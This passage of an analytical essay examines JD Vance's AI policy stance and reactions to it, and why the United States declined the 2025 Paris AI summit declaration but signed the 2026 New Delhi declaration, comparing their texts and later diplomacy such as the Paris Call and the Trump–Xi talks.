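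Young workers are the exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in these occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people do them, a distinction Vance's argument depends on. *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some signs that companies had slowed their hiring of young people.

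Vance's claim was roughly right for most workers in early 2025. His "never" is less certain, because all of these studies measure the effects of weaker systems than those of late 2026, and a shortage of entry-level jobs may be the start of a wider change.

### Reactions in Paris and Washington

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published a commentary titled *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It praises Vance for rejecting precautionary European regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out a new technology without asking first and that governments deal with harms as they appear. This works well when harms are small enough to correct afterwards, but the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration worried governments because some of them might be too large to correct.

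European leaders conceded more to Vance's position than talk of a rift suggests. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". She also promised less red tape and announced €200 billion of investment in European AI. Macron called for both global rules and a European "third way" that would not stifle innovation. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* notes that Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity while opposing foreign rules for American AI. Vance and Macron disagreed more about who should write the rules than about whether to develop AI.

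Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wrote that the next one should concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and fast-approaching economic changes. Vance had spoken at length about the American lead, so Amodei's complaint applies mainly to the other two subjects. By contrast, Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe on the same day that Vance warned that incumbents want regulation.

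### When the companies asked to slow down

A harder test of Vance's suspicion came in September 2026, nineteen months after the Paris summit, when Amodei published a long essay arguing that companies should slow AI development so that they and governments would have time to find and reduce the dangers. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him, and Musk also sought more government oversight. Trump called the concern a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

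On 14 September, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that their push looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the companies hoped to gain. He acknowledged the risks, said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", and hoped that Congress and the White House would agree on any rules so that they would last. He didn't endorse a pause, citing the race with China.

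Within two days, Vance went on the *All-In* podcast and gave up part of the Trojan horse argument. He said everyone he knew told him that Amodei was earnest and that "it's not about regulatory capture". The Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that he argued instead that companies that say they have built Frankenstein should not ask the government for "a one-world governance structure". He said they should stop building it or, if it is too late for that, build defences. He also complained that companies desperate to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models could not get the tools to do so.

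The complaint about defensive tools has some merit, because a company that restricts a powerful model also keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. But the same model can help an attacker, and Vance's own administration had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on security grounds three months earlier. His advice to stop is harder to defend, because he ignores the competition that had already weakened the companies' Seoul pledges. If every American company took the advice, the United States would be pausing alone, which is the outcome Vance argued against in his remarks about China. Asking for more time to reduce dangers is also not the same as calling for world government.

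Vance's policy has changed little since Paris. In early October he compared alarm about AI, and attempts to regulate it, with governments' response to COVID-19, according to *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Some Republicans in Congress have moved further toward regulation than he has. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without losing the AI race, according to Newsday's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described a new Congress inclined toward strict rules and an administration that still preferred light regulation and could veto them.

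His reasons have changed more. In Paris he distrusted safety rules because he distrusted the companies that asked for them. By September 2026 he accepted that the most prominent executive asking for rules was sincere, but he still opposed them. He also invoked Frankenstein, a story about a creature that escapes its maker, where in Paris he had invoked Lafayette's sabre. He used the story to shame the companies, but he was at least discussing a danger that his Paris speech had left out. His answer to it was to leave it to the companies to stop.

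## Why did the United States refuse to sign in Paris and then sign in New Delhi?

The Paris summit closed on the day Vance spoke, with a declaration that China signed but the United States and Britain did not, as Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration alongside more than 80 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Trump was president both times, and his officials were no more supportive of international rules by the second summit. But the text and the host were different, and American officials had far longer to prepare.

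### What the Paris declaration contains

Like the other summit declarations, this one is not binding. The Council of the European Union classes it as a "non-binding instrument" in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its first footnote limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", which excludes military AI. According to the footnote, earlier summits took the same approach.

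The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities. The signatories want to:

- widen access to AI;
- make it open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy;
- encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- steer its effects on jobs;
- make it sustainable;
- coordinate international governance.

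At the Paris summit, nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI projects that serve the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes the shortage of concrete measures and finds no substantial commitment on the environment.

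Two other passages are more relevant to the American refusal. In the first, participants reaffirm their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel on AI. Both ideas come from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, while Biden was president. In the second, participants say that AI's benefits depend on "Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a term that covers disinformation.

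### How many countries signed

Published counts of signatories differ because people used different lists and counted different things. The list that the French president's press office issued on 11 February numbers 58 states, followed by 15 organisations, including the UN, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) uses those figures. But Estonia appears twice, as numbers 15 and 16, so the list contains 57 states, the number Tasioulas, Cofone and Green give in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*.

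A fuller list omits South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican but adds seven other countries, for a total of 61. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives "61 countries and regional blocs", which includes the blocs in the total.

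### What is known about the refusal

The United States gave no reason at the time. CSIS relays reports that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, and any more precise explanation is inference.

The reports fit what the administration was doing elsewhere. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and ended federal diversity programmes. In March 2025, an American diplomat told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. In the first paragraph of the Paris declaration, the signatories promise to speed progress towards those goals. The text gives less support to the complaint about diversity. It uses the word only twice, once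 about the variety of the AI industry and once about languages, although it also mentions gender equality.

Two other passages may have mattered, though CSIS does not mention them. The promise on information integrity was at odds with Vance's speech that day, which attacked the policing of "so-called misinformation". The warning against market concentration was likely to sound like a warning about American companies, which dominated the market.

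Timing may also have played a part. According to the Council of the European Union, EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final version on 4 February. Trump took office on 20 January, so his officials inherited the negotiation and had about two weeks to change the draft. That could help explain why they rejected the text instead of rewriting it, but the Council's note covers only the European side and doesn't show what the Americans asked for.

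Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, later came close to giving an official explanation when he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) that Vance had sought in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". That describes Vance's speech well, but it is a poor reason for rejecting the declaration, because France had already made the same shift. Most of the declaration is about access, jobs and development, but it does include a paragraph on trust and safety, so CSIS overstates the change when it says that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents.

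### The other objections

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson told the Financial Times, in remarks CSIS quotes, that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The first complaint is nearly the opposite of the reported American one, which was apparently that the text contained too much governance. The civil-only footnote can't fully explain the second. Britain had hosted the first summit on the same terms, and a criminal's use of AI to plan a cyberattack is a security problem without being a military one.

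Some safety advocates opposed the declaration because they thought it was too weak. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, calling it extremely vague and unambitious. Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' emphasis on AI safety. A government could have refused to sign out of great concern about safety or none at all, so the missing American signature is weak evidence of how much the United States cared about safety, and Vance's speech is much better evidence.

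### What the United States signed in New Delhi

Kratsios led the American delegation to New Delhi and told the summit on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to an AFP report in Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The next day India released the New Delhi Declaration with the United States among its supporters.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as the initial signatories. Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, with the United States at number 86, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Later signatories had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*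 (2026).

The two declarations cover much of the same ground in noticeably different language.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Commitment to a UN dialogue and a scientific panel; the word "governance" appears five times | International cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty"; the word "governance" never appears |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient systems; concern about demands on energy and natural resources |
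| Inclusion | Digital divides, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Affordable access, skills and "welfare for all"; nothing on human rights or gender |
| Safety | Benefits depend on "Trust and Safety"; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; industry-led measures; no mention of safety or of earlier summits |
| Voluntariness | "Voluntary" appears once, describing promises made at earlier summits | "Voluntary" appears ten times, describing nearly every initiative |

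The New Delhi initiatives include a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions, and principles for retraining workers. The signatories only "take note" of most of them. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the text.

### Which differences could explain the change

Every change shown in the table is one the administration would like, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause, though it can rule some out. The United States was evidently willing to sign a large multilateral text alongside China. It was also willing to endorse passages on AI's use of natural resources and on access for poorer countries, provided the drafters wrote about efficiency and affordability and left out sustainability and gender. If the United States objected to environmental and social language in Paris, it objected more to particular words and commitments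 than to the subjects.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris and points to the words "voluntary" and "non-binding". The words make no legal difference, because the Paris declaration was not binding either. But they may have helped politically, since an official who has just rejected global governance can more easily defend a document that describes itself as voluntary ten times.

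Governance is the best-supported explanation. Signatories backed two specific UN bodies in Paris but none in New Delhi, and this is the only difference that the administration has repeatedly named as a concern. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he said much the same in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration contained no global governance, so signing it was consistent with his position. Brookings notes that he also called regulatory frameworks a "necessity", so he was objecting to international control rather than to all regulation.

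The role of the safety wording is harder to judge. The United States signed the New Delhi text, which was weaker on safety than the Paris one, so safety may have been part of the problem in 2025. But the Paris passage would have required almost nothing of the United States, because it only praised past summits and noted voluntary promises, most of which American companies had made.

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is the oddest part of the comparison, because that declaration offers no clarity on global governance and has only a short section on security. Either Britain had lowered its standards or its stated reasons for refusing in Paris were incomplete. London may not have wanted to take a different position from Washington in either year, though the two texts can't prove that.

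### Did relations with India matter more?

A rival explanation is that the United States signed to please its host, India. At the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) treats this as a sign of warming relations. The two governments also issued their own joint statement on AI.

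The United States also wanted to sell AI technology abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes new parts of the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries American AI technology as a package, or "stack". The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI firms in those packages. A branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, not making all of it themselves, a definition that suited American exports. Rejecting the summit's declaration would have been at odds with courting the same governments as customers.

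Good relations with India are a weak explanation for the change, because India also co-chaired the Paris summit in 2025. The United States refused to sign the declaration that Modi had co-sponsored, even though he was flying on to Washington to meet Trump two days later.

They may have mattered less directly, by influencing what India wrote. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. The draft is almost word for word what countries adopted and already includes the voluntary language. It doesn't show who asked for that language, but a host that wants an American signature has good reason to avoid the subjects Washington has spent a year denouncing. Most likely, the wording made it easy for the United States to sign, and the exports programme and the relationship with India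 made it worthwhile.

### The Paris Call and the talks in Shenzhen

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government publishes it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so it is easy to confuse with the declaration of February 2025. The later document covers development less than the earlier one and is much more direct about risk. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They also describe a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" as a matter of consensus.

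Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

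The American absence fits the governance explanation, since a common evaluation framework is closer to international rule-making than anything in the New Delhi text. But it is limited evidence, because Britain, Germany, Japan and India were not among the six either, and governments decline such texts for many reasons. France itself did not sign a September call by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

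Ten days after the Paris Call, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, where Pacific leaders had gathered for the APEC summit. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep the technology under human control. But Trump also described superintelligence as having harmful elements that need careful management.

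Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions Trump's call for cooperation but no agreed safety mechanism. Until somebody defines the guardrails, the two leaders have only expressed interest in them. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced American AI chips.

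Still, the talks show that Trump objects to global rules but not to every international understanding about AI. He was willing to discuss safety with the rival whose cooperation would matter most. The same week, the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, as relayed by EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Washington has been more willing to make specific arrangements in small groups than in large ones.

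The next AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, one of the two bodies the Paris signatories had promised to start. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to involve developing countries and make AI governance work in practice. The American position on Geneva remains unclear. The Swiss could win an American signature by repeating New Delhi's language, but they would then have trouble saying much about governance.
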